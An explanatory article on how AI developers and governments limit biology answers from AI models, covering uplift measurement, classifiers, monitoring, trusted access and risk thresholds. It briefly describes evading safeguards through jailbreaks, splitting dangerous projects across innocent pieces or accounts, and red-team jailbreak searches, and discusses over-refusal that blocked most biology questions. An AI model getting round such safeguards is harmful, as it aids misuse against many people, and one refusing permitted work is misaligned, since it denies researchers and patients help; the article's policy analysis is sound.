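# Biosecurity and medical-content policy for general-purpose AI models

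## Dual-use biology, uplift and the ways developers limit answers

General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, answer questions and carry out tasks in almost any field, including biology and medicine. Biosecurity policy for these models addresses the risk that someone could use one to help make a biological weapon. Medical-content policy covers what the models tell people about symptoms, test results and treatment. The companies write many of the rules in both areas themselves. Their main difficulty in biosecurity is that students, doctors and vaccine researchers vastly outnumber the people who might want a weapon, and the two groups often ask similar questions.

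### Why biology is hard to police

Biology is *dual-use*, meaning that the same knowledge can serve beneficial or harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A question about growing a virus, or about how a venom affects circulation, could therefore come from a vaccine laboratory, a pharmacology student or someone who intends harm, and the wording may not show which. According to Anthropic, sophisticated actors who intend harm know this and present dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

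Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model altogether is hard to do cleanly, according to *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey of safeguards by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The same knowledge of pathogens and biological sequences lets a model help with vaccines and explain disease. A model may also work out the missing material from the harmless texts that remain.

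Much of this knowledge has long been in libraries and online, but Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website cannot help a person who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process, though a capable model might. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, judges that physical obstacles, such as the need for laboratories, equipment, materials and trained staff, still matter but are weakening. Anthropic places biorisk among low-probability, high-impact risks. Developers give it so much attention, even though they think such an event is unlikely, because a virus can spread far beyond its first target.

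### Measuring uplift

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. Researchers usually estimate it by giving a model to only one of two comparable groups and comparing how many people in each succeed at a task.

In a hypothetical trial, a hundred people attempt a difficult exercise with only a search engine, and 4 succeed. Another hundred also have a chatbot, and 12 succeed. The absolute uplift is 8 percentage points (12% minus 4%), and the ratio is threefold (12 divided by 4). The ratio can be large even when the absolute uplift is small. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is also threefold, but it adds only 0.2 points. The ratio shows how much the model changes one person's chances, while the absolute uplift multiplied by the number of people who try gives the number of additional successes. At 0.2 points, a thousand attempts produce two more successes, which is trivial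 if success means passing an examination but alarming if it means making a weapon.

The answer also depends on the baseline, meaning what the comparison group has in place of the model. Suppose the chatbot group's success rate stays at 12% while the alternative changes:

| Comparison group has | Its success rate | Absolute uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 4% | 8 points | 3.0 |
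| A good textbook | 8% | 4 points | 1.5 |
| An expert friend | 16% | −4 points | 0.75 |

The same chatbot triples a person's chances or lowers them, depending on what it replaces.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave *in silico* (computer-based) biology problems to novices, people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Access to language models, the technology behind chatbots, raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a gain of some 12 percentage points, or roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times is higher because it is an odds ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so when success rates rise, the odds ratio always exceeds the ratio of the success rates, and the gap grows as success becomes common. For example, a rise from 30% to 90% triples the success rate but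 multiplies the odds by 21.

Ratios can also mislead when few people succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a wet lab, where people handle physical materials. The ratio of success rates with and without models was 0.79, which sounds like a drop of a fifth but came from 4 successes among 77 people with models and 5 among 76 without.

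Search engines now write AI summaries, so Zhang and colleagues had the group without a model search in a mode that leaves those summaries out. They also added a second baseline of experts working without language models. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices with only the internet 5.1%, and experts 22.2%. Novices with models therefore scored more than 22 points above novices with only the internet, but less than 6 points above the experts. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have lowered their scores.

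Companies do not stick to one baseline either. In 2025 Anthropic argued for comparing a model with the most easily accessible alternative, which it considered to be the internet. In 2026 Anthropic described significant uplift as capabilities that a malicious actor "could not find anywhere else". Read literally, that is a stricter test, since "anywhere else" includes textbooks, human experts and rival AI models. Under this test, each model provides less uplift as comparable models spread, even while all of them together leave people far more capable than before.

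Measured uplift also depends on whether the model's safeguards are on. Anthropic ran trials in which people drafted plans for acquiring a hypothetical bioweapon, and gave them a version of Claude without safeguards to find the most the model could contribute. The result measures the danger that safeguards have to contain. Members of the public, who use the product with its safeguards on, should get less help.

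### Novices and experts

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says a model could do harm in two ways, by helping people with minimal expertise recreate known biological threats or by helping highly skilled people create weapons. Novice uplift increases the number of people who can do what specialists already can. Expert uplift could make the worst outcome worse by helping someone produce what no specialist has yet produced. The Belfer Center considers lower barriers for inexperienced people the most immediate risk and AI-assisted pathogen design the gravest long-term risk, though it also considers virus design a near-term concern.

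Novice uplift is easier to study than expert uplift because researchers can recruit beginners and give them harmless stand-in tasks. Comparing experts who use a chatbot with experts who use only the internet reveals little, because specialists already know the published literature. A useful test would measure whether the model leads experts to something new, but nobody can safely run one with a dangerous agent.

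Limits on answers also work differently for novices and experts. By default, OpenAI has its models give the public high-level explanations of sensitive biology but withhold step-by-step instructions and help with failed experiments. Novices lack that detail, but an expert may be able to supply it and want only the idea, so the policy probably offers less protection against experts. Company policies reflect this distinction. Developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their own rules require stronger safeguards, and OpenAI defines one of its thresholds by the help a model could give to novices.

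### Four tools for limiting answers

Developers rely mainly on trained refusal, safety classifiers, account monitoring and trusted access. The Frontier Model Forum recommends layering safeguards because each is imperfect and they should fail in different circumstances.

Developers can train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. They show it examples of such requests paired with suitable replies, then reward it for answers preferred by human reviewers or by other AI systems applying written principles. A refusal can be partial, as when a model explains how a vaccine works but leaves out the laboratory procedure. This training changes the model's answers without removing the dangerous information it has learned. Further training can undo the refusals, and users can sometimes get around them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards.

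A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it scores as unsafe. Anthropic writes rules describing permitted and restricted content, then trains the classifier on examples produced from those rules. A blocked request may end in a refusal or in a *fallback*, where a less capable model answers instead. Classifiers can catch a jailbreak that has defeated the model's training. They do less well when a user splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking pieces or spreads it over several accounts.

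Account monitoring addresses that gap by looking for patterns over time, such as weeks of probing around the same forbidden subject, that a single question about a pathogen may not reveal. At OpenAI, automated systems pass some cases to human reviewers, and the company can suspend an account or, in egregious cases, notify the police. The Frontier Model Forum notes that monitoring may sometimes work better than an outright refusal, since a refused user may change tactics and become harder to detect. It also acknowledges that monitoring can reduce privacy and flag honest researchers, whose work can involve the same persistent questions.

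Trusted access loosens the limits for users or institutions that a developer has vetted. Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, approved institutions receive more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, while the company still blocks weapons-related content and watches for abuse. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) adds that the developer should be able to narrow or revoke access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Vetted life scientists can apply to use Mythos, while the general public gets Fable, which has stronger restrictions. Vetting lets a developer consider who is asking as well as what they ask. It can also fail, through stolen credentials or a malicious insider, and it does little for students or independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them.

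### False positives and false negatives

A *false positive* occurs when a safeguard blocks a harmless request. If the model refuses the request, this is usually called over-refusal. A *false negative* occurs when a safeguard lets a harmful request through. With any given classifier, the developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but reducing both requires a better classifier.

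This trade is severe because real misuse is rare. Suppose that ten of a million biology requests are dangerous, and that a classifier correctly judges 99% of the dangerous requests and 99% of the harmless ones. It will probably catch all ten dangerous requests, but it will also block about 10,000 harmless ones. Only roughly one blocked request in a thousand will be dangerous. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises wherever a filter searches a large, mostly innocent population for a rare offense. This is also why developers review flagged requests further before concluding that a user meant harm.

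Even 99% may be too low for the dangerous requests. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI, who rejected that level as insufficient and said, "We basically need, like, near perfection". A determined person can try repeatedly, and one success could be catastrophic. Anthropic therefore blocks some requests that are very likely harmless as a safety margin, and it launched its Fable 5 model in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Such caution mostly burdens people doing useful work. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers, and delaying a treatment also causes harm, though that harm is much harder to count.

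### Weapons and mistaken health advice

The harm discussed so far is rare and comes from users who deliberately misuse a model against other people, possibly a great many of them. Answers to biology questions can also cause a far more ordinary, unintended harm to the person asking, such as when a chatbot misreads a test result or tells someone with a serious illness that care can wait.

The two harms call for nearly opposite remedies because an answer about weapons is dangerous when it is correct, while health advice is dangerous when it is wrong or the user misunderstands it. A more capable model therefore poses a greater risk on weapons questions, and withholding the answer protects people. On health questions, a more capable model may be safer, and withholding the answer may leave a worried person with no advice or with worse advice from elsewhere.

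Biosecurity and medical-content policy overlap because the same filters often catch questions about both weapons and health. Both subjects involve infections, toxins, drug doses and laboratory results, and a classifier has to rely mostly on the text to distinguish them. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it told users to expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms or lab results. The filter, which was meant to guard against weapons, had been diverting patients' questions to a less capable model. It does not check whether medical advice is correct, so those patients lost access to the stronger model without being any better protected from bad answers.

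## How companies and governments define biological harm

The main international treaty on biological weapons prohibits activities based on their purpose, which neither a model nor a filter can determine from the text of a question. AI companies have therefore written their own definitions, based on what a model can do and whom it could help. California, the European Union and the US government have since added others, and a request can fall under one definition but not another.

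### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, restricts biological agents according to their purpose and has no list of banned germs. Its first article forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans equipment designed to deliver them for hostile ends. A laboratory may therefore keep a deadly virus to test a vaccine, but a state that grows the same virus to fill a bomb breaks the treaty, even though the two may do much the same work until a late stage.

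A list of banned agents would have missed any that biologists created later. It might also have outlawed botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, which doctors inject to treat muscle spasms. Quantity is evidence of purpose here, since a clinic needs only minute amounts and would struggle to explain a stockpile.

The Biological Weapons Convention binds states and requires them to ban the same conduct within their borders. US law, for example, makes it a crime for a person to possess a biological agent without a peaceful justification. The convention also commits its members to exchanging scientific information for peaceful purposes, so a blanket ban on discussing pathogens would be hard to reconcile with that commitment.

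A court can judge purpose from records, purchases and the size of a stockpile. A chatbot's developer often has only a few lines of text, so it relies on the topic of a request, the level of detail requested and the user's identity. It can also consider the user's past conduct. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. These are all indirect signs of purpose, and a rule based on topic can block vaccine research that the Biological Weapons Convention protects.

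### What the company thresholds cover

AI companies use capability thresholds to classify models, then apply safeguards that classify requests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has one threshold for non-novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-1 in the company's technical reports) and another for novel ones (CB-2). The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set a single level for CBRN uplift.

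| Threshold | Who gets the help | Help that counts | Stated baseline | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in creating a known threat | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | Adds strong security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Enabling a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle unaided | None for this level | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
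| Anthropic, non-novel | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in obtaining and deploying a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | None | Maintains classifiers, vetted access, jailbreak testing and security |
| Anthropic, novel | A well-resourced team | Replacing a world-leading specialist, from design to deployment | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Extends those protections to more uses and advises policymakers |
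| Google DeepMind, CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale in reference scenarios | None in the definition | Reviews the case for safety before general release |

The lower thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic are similar. Both concern known weapons and people with some scientific education, so OpenAI's "novice" knows more than a complete beginner. Anthropic's threshold covers deploying the weapon as well as making or obtaining it, whereas OpenAI's covers only making it. On paper, a model that helped someone produce an agent but not spread it could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

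OpenAI compares each new model with a 2021 baseline, before ChatGPT, when people had search engines and textbooks but no capable chatbots. A rival's release therefore cannot reduce the measured uplift. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is also fixed, but its 2023 date means it includes early chatbots. A fixed baseline does not show whether holding back one model would make anyone safer, because an attacker might use another. Anthropic allows itself to consider this when the risk from the whole industry is high. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must both approve the risk report.

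The higher thresholds differ more. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can enable an expert to create a new threat comparable to a novel "Class A" agent, the US health authorities' category for the most dangerous pathogens. It also reaches that level if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a dangerous agent, new or known, without human intervention. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns a model that can help a team without the crucial expert make a weapon capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The company has in mind a program that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, but would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

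OpenAI's rule for what happens once a model reaches the threshold is also stricter on paper. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. At its higher threshold, Anthropic promises to apply its existing protections, or stronger ones, to a wider set of uses. It recommends more for the industry as a whole, including defenses that even a well-staffed attacker would be unlikely to defeat reliably, but it declines to commit to that standard unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right about the industry, but Anthropic's commitment is still modest for such a grave capability.

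The "halt" may also be less strict than the word suggests. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it after strengthening its protections and isolating its internal development more strictly. Astra remained at High for biological and chemical risk, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. OpenAI would probably handle a model that reached Critical in biology similarly.

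Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, had separate levels for helping amateurs with known threats and helping experts with novel ones. The later version merged the two and described actors by their resources, so whether a model reaches the merged level depends largely on the scenarios the company chooses for its tests.

Meta defined its limits by outcomes, while xAI used model behavior. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 started from catastrophic outcomes, such as people with low or moderate skill gaining known weapons. Meta committed to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable such an outcome, and to withhold the release of any model that gave significant uplift without uniquely enabling one. Under xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, deployed models should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. This limit is easy to check, but it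 measures how well the safeguard works rather than how dangerous the answered queries are. It also allows a failure rate of almost 5%, though OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke considered 1% too high.

### Anthropic's judgments in 2026

As models improve, it has become harder to tell whether one has crossed a threshold, and developers often act before they are sure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

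Anthropic follows a similar practice at its lower threshold, CB-1. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and did the same with Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Its judgments about the higher threshold, CB-2, have been less clear-cut. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", adding that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

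Under Anthropic's current wording, a model can give significant uplift to a well-resourced team and still fall below the threshold for novel weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of companies' policies, records that the wording before May 2026 concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires the model to substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic (2026) said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern", and according to ConductAtlas it regards the change as a clarification. The new threshold is more specific, but it also seems harder to meet, since a model can speed up a team of experts a great deal without replacing the best of them. Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 is close to the old wording.

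The evidence behind these verdicts depends partly on human judgment. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, found that most of the case rested on exercises in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model. The model failed to supply strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. MCNAIR also found that Anthropic's newest automated test for the higher threshold, an RNA design task, dated from May. Exercises with people resemble real misuse more closely than automated tests do, but they are slow and hard to repeat with every release. A poor result may also mean that the testers did not know how to use the model well.

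Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the newest Mythos was below the higher threshold, but he doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. A company that tests for a capability only after a model is finished has little time to prepare if the model has it.

*Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on whether a model removes particular bottlenecks in making a weapon. It points out that Anthropic introduced protective measures for novel weapons although it had judged that the model fell short of the threshold for them. Anthropic's decisions therefore did not depend on the thresholds alone. The added levels would make decisions in the gray area easier to follow.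 They would do less to address Mowshowitz's worry, since a model that improved suddenly could pass several of them at once.

### Definitions in law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's governance framework restates the casualty threshold as more than 50 "fatalities", which leaves out serious injuries.

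SB 53's threshold of fifty people is far lower than the thousands in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or the pandemic in Anthropic's higher threshold. An attack with a poison that does not spread from person to person could meet it. SB 53 also sets a baseline by excluding information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source, such as a library, that is not an AI model of this kind. A rival chatbot therefore does not count as a public source. Anthropic's scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and the company addresses the statutory definition in separate documents.

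SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and report serious safety incidents, but it does not forbid the release of a model that crosses a given threshold. The state defines the outcomes to avoid and leaves each company to define the capabilities that might lead to them. In OpenAI's governance framework, for example, the three CBRN tiers largely carry over the levels in the company's Preparedness Framework, with Tier 2 worded almost exactly like High and Tier 3 like Critical. Tier 1, the lowest, covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information or minor uplift to experts. Its examples include step-by-step procedures with specific parameters, so by this measure even a Tier 1 model can produce the detail that OpenAI withholds from ordinary users as a precaution. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the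 foundation of its approach, and the newer governance framework applies parts of it to legal duties.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. The definition, which OpenAI adopts nearly word for word, covers enabling CBRN attacks "or accidents", for instance by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing their potential impact. It covers the stages from design and acquisition to release and use. It sets no minimum death toll or fixed baseline, and an accident by a well-meaning researcher can count. Companies set the more detailed measures themselves. A template for developers'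 risk frameworks by METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, has developers compare their results with tiers of systemic risk before deciding whether to proceed.

The US government's July 2026 policy regulates laboratory research. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, describes this policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. It followed a 2025 executive order aimed at "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or easier to spread and could have serious consequences for society. The definition covers such work even when the researcher has good intentions.

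The policy applies when researchers plan to create or modify an agent that meets the definition and resulted from computational work, including work with AI. It does not prohibit purely computational research or the development of models that could design new agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern" such as a country of concern. A scientist may therefore use an AI model to design a dangerous virus without breaching the policy, but the policy applies once the scientist plans to make the virus. This leaves a large amount of harmless computing unrestricted, but it relies on catching a dangerous design before someone outside the policy's reach builds it. The Congressional Research Service notes that no federal law gives the government broad regulatory authority over AI in biology.

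### The argument over who does the testing

Developers run most of the tests used to decide whether their own models have crossed a threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. The EU code calls for independent evaluations except in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

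SecureBio, which builds biological tests for AI models, argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that this is too weak. It acknowledges that some companies already let outsiders test their models, but says that access varies by developer, the companies often set the scope themselves, and nothing obliges them to act on the findings. It wants the US government to require independent biological testing of any model the government buys or uses. Developers that submit to testing and address the risks would receive some protection from lawsuits. Virginia has ordered a study of a voluntary version, in which expert bodies would check models against safety benchmarks and certify those that pass.

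SecureBio has an interest in a market for such tests, but the weakness it describes is visible in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if the model covered by a risk report has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report is so heavily redacted that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. Crossing either biological threshold does not trigger a review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at any time. The reviewing organization must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly complete report, and may publish its disagreements. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that developers test for catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to a government agency.

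Independent testing would not solve the scientific problem. SecureBio itself expects dangerous ability in biology to emerge along a spectrum of uplift, without a single clear line. An outside tester using computer-based tasks has the same difficulty as the company in judging whether a high score means a model could help someone make a real weapon. But the outside tester has no product waiting for release, which matters most when the judgment is close.

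### The Johns Hopkins proposal

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and their colleagues argued in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) that asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" is ambiguous and too narrow. The question also makes little sense for a model trained on genomes, which may not write plans at all. The researchers would instead ask whether a model makes large-scale harm meaningfully more likely, "regardless of human intent". They are concerned with work capable of causing a new pandemic in people, its equivalent in animals or plants, or other widespread environmental harm.

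The Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* page lists two AI capabilities that governance should cover at a minimum. The first is greatly speeding up or simplifying the return of viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories and could start a pandemic. The second is substantially helping to create new pathogen variants or new biological constructs that could start one.

A short list leaves most of biology unrestricted. Pannu and colleagues think almost all biological research can be done at minimal risk to society, and a filter built around two capabilities should interrupt far fewer people than one built around infections and toxins in general. Because the list doesn't depend on intent, it also covers accidents, which a search for malicious users would miss. But it excludes chemical weapons and biological agents, such as anthrax, that rarely pass between people. An anthrax attack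 could still kill more than 50 people and so meet California's test. The Center concedes, with the words "at a minimum", that other harms need rules too.

### One request under several definitions

Suppose a user asks why a virus has stopped growing in a laboratory's cell cultures and says the work is for a vaccine. The result of the convention's test depends on whether the user is telling the truth. OpenAI's default rule for the public would allow a general explanation but not detailed troubleshooting, while a vetted institution could get more detail.

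For the company thresholds, the exchange matters as evidence of what the model can do. OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 include accurate, successful troubleshooting that a non-specialist would struggle to find online or in manuals. A model that could reliably rescue failing cultures of this kind would therefore look more like one at the High level, especially if it could do the same with dangerous viruses. This ability would be almost no evidence that the model meets Anthropic's higher threshold, because a great many laboratory workers can fix a failing culture. That threshold concerns skills that perhaps a few hundred people have.

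SB 53 would exclude the chatbot's answer if a published manual contained much the same advice. The answer could contribute to a systemic risk under the EU code, even if the user were honest, if this sort of help made a serious accident more likely. The US research policy would not apply to the answer, but it would apply to the laboratory if its plan were to make the virus more dangerous in the way the policy defines.

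Under the Johns Hopkins proposal, the identity of the virus matters most. Help with a weakened vaccine strain would normally fall outside the two capabilities. A model that made it much easier to bring back an extinct virus that could start a pandemic would fall within the first, even if the user was telling the truth about the vaccine.

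## OpenAI's limits on biology answers and its access scheme for scientists

OpenAI published its current approach to biology questions in June 2025, when it expected its next models to reach its High threshold. The approach limits answers to the public mainly by how much practical detail they contain. Since then, OpenAI has strengthened the filters that enforce this limit and opened several programs that let approved institutions get the detail it withholds from the public.

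### The June 2025 rule

Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse requests that are explicitly harmful or would help someone make a biological weapon, and give only partial answers to dual-use requests. OpenAI's examples of dual-use subjects are virology experiments, immunology and genetic engineering, which together cover a large part of modern biology. On these, the model should offer "high-level insights that support expert understanding" but leave out actionable steps and anything specific enough for a novice to misuse. OpenAI considers detailed step-by-step instructions and wet-lab troubleshooting especially risky.

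OpenAI called this default deliberately cautious and said it would not wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It had already put early versions of the safeguards on models below the High threshold, such as o3. It then applied the High classification to ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, and to GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card (safety report) describes both decisions as precautions taken without definitive evidence.

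With GPT-5, OpenAI also introduced a training method called safe completion, which suits a rule about how much detail to give. Earlier models mostly learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it. With safe completion, the model learns to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules.

### One question, followed until the detail stops

If a student asks ChatGPT how manufacturers make flu vaccine, the model can explain why the vaccine changes each year and how it prepares the immune system. It can add that many manufacturers grow the virus in hens' eggs or cultured cells, then inactivate it and purify the parts they need. Textbooks contain the same information, and nobody could carry out the work from it. If the student asks why some strains grow less well than others, the model can still answer in general terms, because the explanation is about how viruses adapt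 to their hosts.

Later the student joins a laboratory and asks for a written procedure with quantities and timings, or describes a failed batch and asks what to change. The student's purpose is still harmless, but a full answer would now give practical steps for growing a respiratory virus. Under the default rule, the model should not provide the procedure or diagnose the batch, though it might mention broad reasons why such work fails and suggest asking a supervisor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment among the kinds of help the company's filters restrict.

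Applying the rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether the student is honest, because an attacker posing as a student would get the same general explanation, and the answer would stop at the same point. This makes the rule easier to apply than a test of purpose, but it also denies honest students more detailed help. The boundary is also less sharp than the example suggests, since a good general explanation of why a strain grows poorly already gives the reader some idea of what to try next.

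### Monitors, reviewers and suspensions

OpenAI uses monitors as well as the model itself to enforce the rule. In June 2025 it said that these monitors covered every product that used its frontier models. If a monitor flags an answer as unsafe, it blocks the answer and triggers an automated review, and human reviewers step in when needed.

By the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, this monitoring had two stages. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules, identifies the answer's threat category, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. In higher-risk uses, another classifier reads GPT-6 Astra's activations, the numerical patterns inside it as it writes, and can pause an answer partway through while a separate check assesses whether the content is harmful.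 OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so one trick is less likely to defeat both.

OpenAI may also act on accounts that repeatedly seek practical help. Once an account passes a set level of risk, OpenAI may review it in more depth. Short of suspending the account or notifying the police, the company can monitor it more closely, block more of its requests or invite the user to apply for trusted access. Businesses that build apps on OpenAI's models can label each customer's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest. Even so, OpenAI calls enforcement against accounts "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

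For its most sophisticated tests of these layers, OpenAI paired biologists with specialists in breaking safeguards. It had found that most of the specialists could not judge whether a biology answer was dangerous, and that most biologists had little experience of breaking safeguards. Before Astra's release, four private firms looked for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden help while leaving the model useful, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI still thinks any model of this type probably has some jailbreaks that work across many requests, and it aims to ensure that finding them takes a lot of time and resources.

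### The assumptions behind the rule

OpenAI withholds troubleshooting help because it thinks one of the main obstacles for novices is learning to work in a wet lab, especially the tacit knowledge that people pick up through practice and rarely write down. It also expects that an attacker would need tailored help repeatedly, over many steps, so it is less concerned about a single bad answer getting past one layer of defense than about persistent probing.

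In June 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its capability assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways" and cannot definitively predict real-world misuse. This leaves much room for interpretation in the Astra results. OpenAI gave the model four written tests of laboratory knowledge and compared its scores with thresholds based on human experts' performance.

| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
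|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra had passed three of the four thresholds and should count as High as a precaution. However, Astra passed the tacit knowledge test only because OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers. This is reasonable because a model trained to withhold biology might otherwise look less capable than it is. But it makes the 90% score an upper limit, and the more thoroughly OpenAI trains its models to refuse, the less it can learn from these tests about the models' knowledge. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative.

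All four tests are written, and OpenAI says wet-lab studies could change its conclusion. If written tests exaggerate how much a model would help a novice in the lab, OpenAI is withholding more from the public than it needs to. The company could also be wrong about what holds attackers back. For example, if their main obstacle is poor planning or a lack of ideas, a rule about laboratory detail would protect against the wrong kind of help.

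### The Model Spec and GPT-6

OpenAI's broadest statement of how its models should behave is its public Model Spec. The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), lists using the models to help create biological weapons as a red line, alongside genocide and terrorism. In October 2026 the company reorganized the document around five values, including minimizing harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

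The revision therefore keeps the ban on helping with weapons but makes answers to dual-use questions depend more on judging consequences. It also has a section on using context, such as earlier conversations, to understand what a person intends. A long record of coursework might make the vaccine student's question look more innocent, although an attacker could build one too. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in hard cases. If so, they will be of limited help in biology, where hard cases are common.

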